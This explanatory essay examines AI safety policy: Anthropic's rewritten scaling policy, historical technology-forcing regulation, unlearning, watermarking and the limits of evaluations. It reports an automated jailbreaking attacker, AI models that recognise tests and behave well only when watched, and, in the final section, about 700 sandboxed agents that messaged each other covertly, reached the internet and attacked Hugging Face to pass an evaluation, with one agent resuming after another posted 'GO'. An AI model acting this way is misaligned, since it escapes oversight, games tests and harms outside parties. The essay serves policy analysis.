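The rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what the company will do regardless of its competitors. The difference is clearest for AI that could replace large teams of top researchers. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that neither states nor the developer's own chief executive could use it to cause a catastrophe. Meeting this standard would probably require SL4 security, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone. Regardless of what others do, it plans to complete certain security research projects, monitor its AI development closely, assess its models' alignment and publish the results.

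Anthropic also dropped the general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps a conditional promise. If the company has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model of this kind, it will delay development as necessary until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. The policy also keeps the ASL-3 protections already in place.

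Two kinds of document replace the higher ASLs. Risk reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. The roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It reports its own progress as follows:

| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
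| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects started by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data to detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Marked complete on 8 July |
| Finish the first stage of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without comparable physical security |
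| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check training data and models against Claude's constitution, a document describing how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired; some testing was less extensive than planned |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants in the bug bounty programme do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
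| Automate investigations of attacks, and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Make a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress; Anthropic has added goals |

The goal on jailbreaks is the best evidence that the roadmap can also produce methods. When Anthropic set the goal in February, it was only moderately confident of success and described the work as a research problem. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports a test that compared an automated attacker with people who had tried to break the company's biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated attacker beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the people had weeks or months. Anthropic designed and graded the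 test itself, and it has promised a fuller account.

The retired goal was the one most directly concerned with alignment. Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution and found none that its existing reviews had missed, so it ended the routine checks. The data may have been sound, or the check may have been too weak to detect conflicts. Anthropic plans to think further about which alignment goals are useful. For now, the only replacement is keeping the public constitution up to date.

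The first three goals in the table involved starting projects or writing documents, and Anthropic had said it was highly confident about the first two. The company also changed its priorities. In May it postponed part of the work on the mock environment to concentrate on ordinary security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A rigid requirement would have made these changes harder, but readers have only Anthropic's word that it made each one for safety reasons.

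Anthropic has changed the policy four times since February. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate. Later that month, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to demand an outside review of a risk report. Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only if a report covers AI that could automate research on that scale and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4 followed in July.

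In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively. They think admitting that a promise won't be kept is better than leaving it in place, and they value the reports on internal models. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for the goals, so that outsiders had something definite to check.

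### The critics' explanation

Critics focus more on enforcement than on difficulty. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the only penalty for breaking the old promises was that people would be angry. He thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before a launch forced it to, but that it should still face consequences for breaking its word. He also expects a list of aspirations to be a weaker incentive than the threat of a pause. In a second post on the details of the policy, he objects that Anthropic has promised to make good arguments for its decisions but also gets to decide "what is a good argument."

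Much of the anger is about how firm the old promises were. Since 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepts that many employees, including himself, made the promises sound firmer than they should have. Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable, but blames Anthropic for publishing it.

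Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, thinks the promises may have done harm beyond the company. He says people used them to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas replies that the aim was to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the promises that led to the classifiers also made binding rules less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

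The critics also have some evidence that companies set themselves low standards. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to the RSP, according to Williams and Freund. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. A framework that combined the best score on every criterion would score only a little over 50%. These scores measure written policies, not companies' conduct, and they predate version 3.0 of the RSP.

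### Difficulty or enforcement

In the incentive model, a company benefits from research only if the research improves its chance of complying and the company expects a real loss if it fails to comply. Karnofsky's explanation concerns the first condition, and the critics' explanation concerns the second. Karnofsky's better explains the difference between the levels, because Anthropic built the classifiers for ASL-3 even though nobody outside the company could enforce that level either.

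However, a company that writes its own rule can also rewrite it, which limits what it can lose. Suppose that obeying the rule after missing a target would mean a pause costing $5 billion, while rewriting it would cost $500 million in lost trust. A company that missed the target would rewrite the rule. A legal requirement that it couldn't change would leave it facing the full $5 billion. These invented figures show when the difference matters, assuming that some loss is certain if the company misses the target:

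| Target | Cost of research | Improvement in the chance of complying | Value under the company's own rule | Value under a rule it can't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | $100 million | 50 points | $250 million: worth doing | $2.5 billion: worth doing |
| Difficult | $400 million | 20 points | $100 million: not worth doing | $1 billion: worth doing |
| Impossible | $400 million | None | Nothing | Nothing |

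The classifiers fit the first row, where the company does the research under either kind of rule. SL5 security seems to belong in the third row for now, so stricter enforcement would not have produced it. The two explanations conflict over the second row, which may include SL4 security. A company might achieve SL4 by accepting a long delay, but it wouldn't accept the delay if it could more easily rewrite the rule. An outside enforcer could change that, but it would also have to bind Anthropic's competitors to answer Karnofsky's objection to pausing alone.

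The model also supports part of the critics' case against the roadmap. A company that has to choose achievable goals can choose ones it would have reached anyway, and so do well without any extra research. The automated attacker shows that this doesn't always happen, but Anthropic faced no formal consequence for retiring the alignment goal. A missed goal would matter more if an independent body helped choose the goals and graded the results.

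Karnofsky thinks that, in the present political climate, governments will find it much easier to require what AI companies already do than what no company does yet. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which companies had already adopted voluntarily. He doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. He therefore wants companies to adopt more safeguards that don't slow them down, so that legislators can gradually make them compulsory. thezvi replies that this is a reason to make firm commitments, since a company that promises less gives legislators less to write into law.

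## What happened when laws required methods that did not exist

Karnofsky expects governments to require mainly what AI companies already do, but legislators have sometimes gone further. In 1970 the United States Congress ordered car makers to cut pollution to levels that no production car had reached, which led to the catalytic converter becoming standard on new cars within about a decade. The European Union has since passed laws on personal data and AI that depend on methods researchers had not finished developing, with more mixed results so far.

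### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required manufacturers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, said Congress should decide what public health required, even if it asked companies to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Ford had told Congress that existing technology "would not permit us to continue to produce cars after January 1, 1975", according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

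The law was a clear case of technology forcing, but engineers already had the idea of a catalytic converter. In this device, exhaust passes over a metal such as platinum, which speeds up the reactions that turn pollutants into harmless gases. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, traces the idea to the car makers. In 1957 their joint research group called converters the most promising way to reduce hydrocarbons, but warned against expecting them soon, partly because the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst.

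Car makers then made little use of the idea. In 1967 a cabinet secretary testified that the technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. Both facts come from *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on the 1975 limits.

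Car makers in California had already reversed a claim of infeasibility within months. Under a 1963 law, the state could require exhaust controls a year after it certified that practical devices existed. In March 1964 the car makers said that the 1967 model year was the earliest they could manage. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from outside suppliers. By August the car makers had found that they could meet the standard for 1966 with their own engine adjustments. The suppliers lost the sale, but because of their devices the car makers could no longer claim that nobody could comply.

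The 1970 law let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits by one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and could show that no effective technology was available. The National Academy of Sciences would study the question independently. Five manufacturers applied for the postponement in 1972. The EPA had results from 500 test cars, and only one met the 1975 limits. Nobody had driven a car with a complete control system for the required 50,000 miles. The Academy reported that the technology was not yet available, but thought the larger manufacturers might have it in time if they could replace worn catalysts and buy fuel with little lead.

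William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the delay because he predicted that companies could improve existing converters before production began. The court accepted that he could rely on a prediction, but in February 1973 it sent the decision back because it wanted better support for his. It reasoned that a mistaken refusal would do more harm than a mistaken delay. About 28% of American workers outside farming made their living from cars, so the government could hardly stop the industry from selling them.

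Ruckelshaus granted the year's delay in April and set interim limits, with stricter ones for California, where about a tenth of the country's new cars were sold (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973). Manufacturers would have to fit converters to every new passenger car there, and so would learn to mass-produce them before using them nationwide. The table gives the limits in grams per mile and the results of a Volvo test three years later.

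| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California limits for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits under the 1970 law | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Volvo test cars, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |

About 81% of new cars in the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. The government had also made petrol stations sell unleaded fuel, which car makers could not have done alone.

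Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove because the first converters worked by adding oxygen to hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, whereas breaking down nitrogen oxides requires removing it. A three-way converter can do both at once, but only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight. Volvo, Saab, the catalyst maker Engelhard and the parts maker Bosch solved this with a sensor that measures oxygen in the exhaust and a control system that adjusts the fuel. In early 1975 a General Motors vice-president called three-way converters "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California announced that a Volvo had met all the original limits and used less fuel than the dirtier models.

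Critics of the Volvo test pointed out that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, that the catalyst used scarce rhodium, and that nobody had shown the system worked on larger engines. Engineers got it working on larger engines within a few years. According to Dexter, Volvo and Saab adopted the system because rising costs in Sweden were hurting their American sales and they wanted to compete on technology. If they hadn't adopted it, the American companies might have persuaded Congress that the limit was unreachable.

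The industry met the requirement late and only in part. After further delays, the original limit on hydrocarbons took effect in 1980 and the one on carbon monoxide in 1981. In 1977, a year after the Volvo test, Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram per mile. Still, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues report in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99% since national standards began.

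### Why the emissions law worked better than the airbag rule

Car makers might have developed converters anyway, so the sequence of events alone doesn't prove that the law caused them to. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, looked for the law's effect in patents on emission controls from 1970 to 1998. They concluded that the standards had induced innovation and that American firms had become more innovative relative to their foreign rivals. A patent count is a weak measure of how good the inventions were, and Volvo's success shows that a foreign firm could still produce the most important one. But the finding fits the fact that companies had known about converters for over a decade without putting them on ordinary cars.

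A similar rule on airbags, for the same industry at about the same time, had a very different result. In 1970 the American road safety agency ordered manufacturers to protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973, without relying on them to fasten a belt. Yet airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years, according to Gerard and Lave (2007) in *Experiments in technology forcing*.

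They attribute the difference to politics and regulation, not to airbags being more complex or expensive. The EPA could grant only one year's delay, and car makers needed an Act of Congress to get more. The safety agency could postpone its own rule, so manufacturers had more to gain from arguing with it. Companies also differed in how seriously they took the EPA. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the government would enforce the law. Hudson summarises this explanation, from Gerard and Lave's 2005 work, in *Regulator credibility*.

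Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that this account assumes both technologies were ready by the mid-1970s. They argue that a device may still need a lot of work from a company and its suppliers after the company introduces it, and that historians should examine that work before attributing the difference to politics. The criticism is fair, but the incentive that Gerard and Lave describe remains. A company facing a difficult engineering problem has even more reason to seek a delay if the regulator can easily grant one.

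The more serious limitation of the comparison with AI is that a car's exhaust is easy to measure. Regulators can run the car through a fixed driving cycle, collect the gas and weigh each pollutant. They know which pollutants they want to reduce, and chemists can explain how a catalyst removes them. A test of whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon has no comparable unit of measurement, and a model that passes may fail when a user phrases the request differently.

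Even good instruments for measuring car emissions did not prevent cheating. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Investigators caught this by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Evaluators have no equally simple way to catch an AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### The right to erasure and machine unlearning

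The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to erasure. Someone who withdraws consent, for example, can often require a company to delete their personal data "without undue delay". The company can delete a record from a database, but the regulation doesn't specify what to do about a neural network trained on that record, in which each piece of training data has slightly changed a very large number of values.

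Companies could already comply with a deletion request by deleting the record and retraining the network from the beginning, but this was expensive. If training cost $50 million, a company that received one valid request a week would spend $2.6 billion a year. Researchers therefore wanted a cheaper way to get the same result.

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang described this problem in 2015, before the EU adopted the GDPR, and called it machine unlearning. Besides protecting privacy, they wanted to remove false data planted by attackers and mistaken entries that spoiled recommendations. Their method works for systems that use training data only through totals. A simple spam filter, for example, relies on counts of how often each word appears in spam and in other email. To make the filter forget a message, an engineer subtracts that message's words from the counts, which leaves the filter exactly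 as it would have been without the message.

Neural networks have no such totals, because each step of training starts from the values the previous step produced. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues later suggested dividing the training data into parts, training a separate network on each part and letting the networks vote. With 20 parts, a company that receives one request retrains only one network, on a twentieth of the data. But 20 requests about randomly chosen records would affect about 13 of the 20 parts. The company could save money by handling requests in batches, though a long wait would be hard to reconcile with "without undue delay". Each network also learns from less data, which tends to make it less accurate.

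Most developers of large language models can't afford to split training in this way, so researchers use an approximation, training an existing model a little further so that it no longer reproduces the unwanted information. The goal is still to match the model that the company would have obtained by starting again without the data. Checking the approximation properly would require building that model, which is the expense the approximation is meant to avoid.

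*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why even a perfect unlearning method would not do everything policymakers hope. The paper, by computer scientists and legal scholars from universities and companies including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's answers. Suppose a doctor asks a company to erase her home address. The company could remove her web page from the training data and retrain the model, but the model might still learn the address from a directory. The company could instead filter the address out of every answer, but the address might remain in the model for anyone who obtained a copy.

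Newer experiments suggest that approximate methods often suppress knowledge more than they remove it. In late 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to make a model forget without losing its general usefulness. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed the models to four-bit numbers, a common way of making them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. The compression apparently erased the small changes that had been suppressing the knowledge.

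Researchers can remove one person's data from simple systems, and from larger ones that engineers designed to be retrained in parts. For large language models trained in the usual way, they don't yet have an affordable method that reliably removes the data and lets an outsider confirm the result. The GDPR gave researchers a reason to work on the problem, and many of their papers cite it, but Cao and Yang had started before the regulation.

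It is also unclear what the law requires of a trained model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, and that they could order a company to delete a model developed unlawfully. Such an order would give a developer a strong reason to pay for better unlearning methods, though a developer that could persuade the regulator that its model contained no personal data would have less need for them.

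### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that a computer can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. In many cases, people who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must also disclose that AI generated or altered the content.

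The phrase about feasibility reverses Muskie's approach. A provider that can't build a robust marker because nobody knows how may still comply, so the duty gives it little reason to look for one. It may even have a reason not to look, since a better method could raise the standard it has to meet. But once one company shows that a method works at reasonable cost, its competitors can't easily claim it's infeasible. The duty is therefore better suited to spreading a new technique than to producing one.

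Researchers had already developed some of the techniques. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a watermark for text that works by biasing a model's choice of words. Before the model produces each word, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software makes green words slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count the green words. If a text has *T* words, of which *g* are green, and half the vocabulary is green each time, the detector calculates

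*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (½√*T*).

A person who doesn't know the rule should use about 100 green words in a 200-word text. If the text has 140, *z* is about 5.7, and the chance of a result that extreme is less than one in 100 million.

In a simplified case where someone rewrites half the words, the 100 surviving words include 70 green ones and the 100 new words include 50, so the total falls to 120 and *z* to 2.8. A detector set to catch the rewritten version would wrongly flag about 2,300 of every million texts that people wrote themselves, while a stricter detector would miss the rewritten version. Short texts and factual answers are also hard to mark because the model has few words to choose between.

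Text watermarks can nevertheless work on a large scale. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that it had tested its watermark, SynthID, on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot without users noticing a loss of quality. Images and video give engineers more room to hide a signal than text does. Engineers can also attach signed information about a file's origin, although anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot. Open-weight models remain a problem for all these methods, because a user who runs the software can often remove the step that adds the mark.

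Marking is closer than unlearning to the catalytic converter in 1970, because these results show that working versions exist and that engineers can measure how well the marks survive editing. A regulator could in principle require a detector to catch a stated share of marked texts after a standard set of changes, with a stated limit on false alarms, but Article 50 sets no such thresholds.

The Commission relied on a voluntary code of practice to explain how providers could comply. Independent experts wrote the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission released the final version on 10 June 2026, 53 days before the duty took effect. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for proving compliance. A company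 that waited for the final text would have had little time to develop a new watermark, so the code was more likely to influence which existing tools companies used.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) had announced. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes a transitional period that the Commission had also proposed for marking synthetic content. As of December 2026, it is too early to tell whether the duty will lead companies to do research they would not otherwise have done.

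### High-risk systems and the missing standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the one on accuracy, leave the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. A company may use another method, but must itself show that the method is good enough.

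In May 2023, the Commission asked for the AI standards to be delivered by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date for several reasons. Legislators did not finish the Act until 2024, so the drafters began with a text that was still changing. The drafters also work by consensus among national delegations, and each standard then goes through public consultation and a vote. Finally, they lacked the decades of practice that engineers can draw on when writing a standard for lifts. The AI standards had to cover matters such as robustness and risks to fundamental rights, where practice was new and people disagreed about how to measure success.

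By autumn 2025, companies were facing rules that would apply the following August, but they did not have the documents that were supposed to explain them. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to have standards, common specifications and guidelines ready before the rules begin.

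The Commission had first proposed to link the dates to the standards. The rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards or guidelines were available, and to AI in products 12 months after, but no later than the dates in 2027 and 2028. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

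The fixed dates seem better for encouraging work on the standards. Under the original proposal, companies that sent experts to the drafting committees could have gained time by letting the work drag on. A fixed date removes that advantage, unless companies expect the EU to move it again. The EU has already moved it once, a few days before the deadline, so it will be harder to convince companies that it won't do so again.

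Ruckelshaus also granted a delay, but he required car makers to meet tighter interim limits everywhere and install converters in California. The Omnibus has no comparable first stage for the high-risk duties, so companies have less reason to try out methods of compliance before December 2027. The EU could have applied the rules earlier to a few uses for which good tests already exist and learned from the results.

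The delay may also permanently exempt some systems, because it gives companies longer to put them on the market before the high-risk rules take effect. Under the Act, those rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarifies this exemption.

### The code for general-purpose models

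The EU used a quicker and looser method for the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks that could affect society widely. A code of practice explains how to comply until harmonised standards exist. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and the duties took effect the following month.

The code's drafters were able to finish partly because they left many questions open. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* counted 107 uses of the word "appropriate" in the safety and security section of the third draft. For example, developers were to assess risks at "appropriate" milestones during training and have "appropriate" procedures for deciding when to pause. The final code also leaves questions open by relying on the state of the art, particularly for evaluations.

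The magazine shows why drafters might avoid specifying more. A student had recently built a small nuclear fusion device in his kitchen in 36 hours with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer might test how much its next model would help a beginner do something similar by having 100 copies of the model plan the device and order the parts. But nobody had an accepted answer to whether training should stop if six copies succeeded, or if 60 did, and the developer would have to repeat the test as the model improved.

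The code also has to limit how long testing takes, and the draft suggested that at least 20 business days could be enough to assess most systemic risks before release. As models become able to do more things, and to work on each for longer, evaluators will need more tests, and longer ones. Inference Magazine concludes that suitable tools for regulating AI development don't yet exist. It also raises the concern that the code gives too much power to EU officials, who could order very long tests as easily as accept weak ones.

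Vague wording has an advantage in a young field. A duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations becomes stricter when someone invents a better evaluation, even if legislators don't amend the law. But the developers run most of the evaluations that define the state of the art. If none of them pays for long studies with beginners, each can say that such studies are not yet normal practice.

### What the converter had that the others lacked

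Engineers had a working catalytic converter before Congress required one. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that requires technology shown to be feasible in experiments but not yet ready for wide commercial use. Watermarks meet that condition for many kinds of content, and unlearning meets it for simple models but not for large language models. The high-risk rules include some requirements that engineers can meet and others that they can't yet define.

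Airbags also had a working prototype, and the rule still stalled, so a prototype is not enough. Congress made the emissions limits hard to escape by writing them into the law as numbers and allowing the EPA only one short delay. Car makers could not comply by describing their efforts. European legislators instead allowed for infeasibility in Article 50 and postponed the high-risk rules when the standards were late. Both decisions were reasonable, because a strict limit on something nobody can measure would have punished companies more or less at random, but they also reduced the pressure to find new methods.

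Outside suppliers mattered as much as the limits did. Engelhard made money only if car makers had to buy catalysts, so it had a strong incentive to show that the standards were achievable. In 1972 it announced that a converter had lasted 50,000 miles within the 1975 limits. Ford disputed the test. According to Dexter, Engelhard's officials later claimed that Chrysler had dropped Engelhard as a supplier to punish it for contradicting Chrysler in public. Chrysler denied this and said its reasons were economic.

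Firms that sell watermarks, safety filters or evaluations could play the same part in AI, but they would depend on developers for access to models, as evaluators already do. Ruckelshaus, by contrast, could compel companies to provide evidence. He subpoenaed test results from the car manufacturers that had not applied for a delay and from the firms that made the catalysts.

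## Can a requirement be written before the research is done?

Regulators could test cars against the 1970 exhaust limits before any production car met them. Russell and others who want requirements first think a regulator can set the goal and leave the method to developers. This can work if someone can check whether a developer has met the goal. For many of the risks that worry AI researchers, how to check is still an open research problem.

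### How many tests a limit needs

Suppose a law allows a model to give dangerous help in no more than one conversation in a million. The developer runs *n* independent tests and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident, an evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Solving

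(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A limit of one in a million therefore needs about three million clean tests. If a single test fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million to show the same thing.

The table is based on assumed costs of one cent to run and mark a short chat and $4 for a longer test. The $4 is the hourly cost of the agents in Chen and colleagues' study.

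| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Cost of short chats | Cost of one-hour agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $12,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | $30,000 | $12 million |
| One in 100 million | 300 million | $3 million | $1.2 billion |

A large company could afford most of these, so a numerical limit looks practical. But the calculation assumes that evaluators draw the tests at random from the conversations the model will have in real use and notice every failure. If they miss half the failures, they need twice as many tests. The method also doesn't work for Russell's proposed limit on the risk of extinction, which is set per year instead of per conversation.

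The assumption of random sampling fails when an attacker chooses the prompts. If a model exactly met the limit, failing on one prompt in a million, ordinary users would hardly ever see a failure. But an attacker who used a program to try a million different prompts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, and could then reuse and share the prompt that worked. The failure rate would be close to 100% for anyone using that prompt.

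A regulator could instead define the limit by effort. Underwriters Laboratories rates some safes by how many minutes they resist skilled people with specified tools. A rule for AI could require a system to withstand 3,000 hours of paid experts looking for a universal jailbreak, which is roughly what Anthropic's prototype classifiers withstood. Such a rule leaves the method open, and an outsider can check compliance. But attacks take less effort over time. Anthropic's automated attacker already works much faster than people, so a rule that counted human hours would need revising.

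A model that recognises tests causes a different problem. If it recognises 99% of them and always behaves well when it does, only 30,000 of the three million tests show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper limit on its failure rate in those cases then rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Evaluators can't correct for this because they don't know what share of the tests the model recognised. As with strategic errors in debate, a model could behave badly only where it mattered. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models think nobody is watching.

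One remedy is to check a random sample of real conversations after release. This reduces users' privacy somewhat, and it detects failures only after they happen, which may be acceptable for bad tax advice but not for help with a weapon.

### A biological threshold that nobody can read

Anthropic's ASL-3 rule on misuse covered models that could significantly help novices make biological weapons. To apply such a rule, someone has to measure how much a model helps and decide how much help is significant.

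*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public attempt at the measurement, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 153, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

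Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

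If a law had set the threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success, this trial could not show whether the models had crossed it. The best estimate is less than a doubling, but the interval runs from a moderate decrease in the chance of success to an increase well over the limit. The trial would be more useful for a looser threshold, such as tripling, because it probably rules out an increase that large for these models.

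The trial was also too small for such a rare outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a separate survey, biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need more than 600 people to raise that chance to 80%. The forecasts also suggest that officials could go wrong if they set a threshold by asking experts, since these experts expected AI to more than double the success rate.

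Results from a larger trial would still lag behind new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before this trial had ended, and its results came out six months later. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. On the other hand, the researchers provided the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

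Written tests are much faster than laboratory trials, but they may not measure how much a model helps a novice. Similar models had done well on biology questions that experts wrote in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Novices who used the models more were no better at growing cells, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

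Anthropic's announcement of its rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most of the biology tests that its staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported the laboratory trial to get better evidence, but it found the results ambiguous and already had more powerful models by the time they arrived. It applied the stronger safeguards to its own models as a precaution, which did nothing about other developers' models. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case.

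### A danger that the tests didn't cover

Evaluators at least knew they wanted to measure biological risk. In July 2026, hacking tests at OpenAI produced a danger they weren't designed to detect.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It gave each agent a separate task in a sandbox and intended the agents to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents in earlier training runs had already found a way to leave one another notes in a service that supplied software packages. In early July, staff rebuilt the service after an outage and cleared the notes without understanding what they meant. Agents soon set up a new message board. They used it to share ways of reaching the internet, to divide up work and eventually to break into Hugging Face, where they hoped to find material that would help them pass the evaluation.

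About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to METR's independent count, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Evaluators who examined one agent at a time could have missed the danger. An agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. If evaluators had tested the first agent alone, they would probably have recorded a refusal.

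According to the Armenian news site mitk.am, Russell told British legislators in September that standard evaluations test a single AI system. He said that thousands of communicating agents had done something none could have done alone. Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control* reports that the experts Politico interviewed want developers to test agents in large groups.

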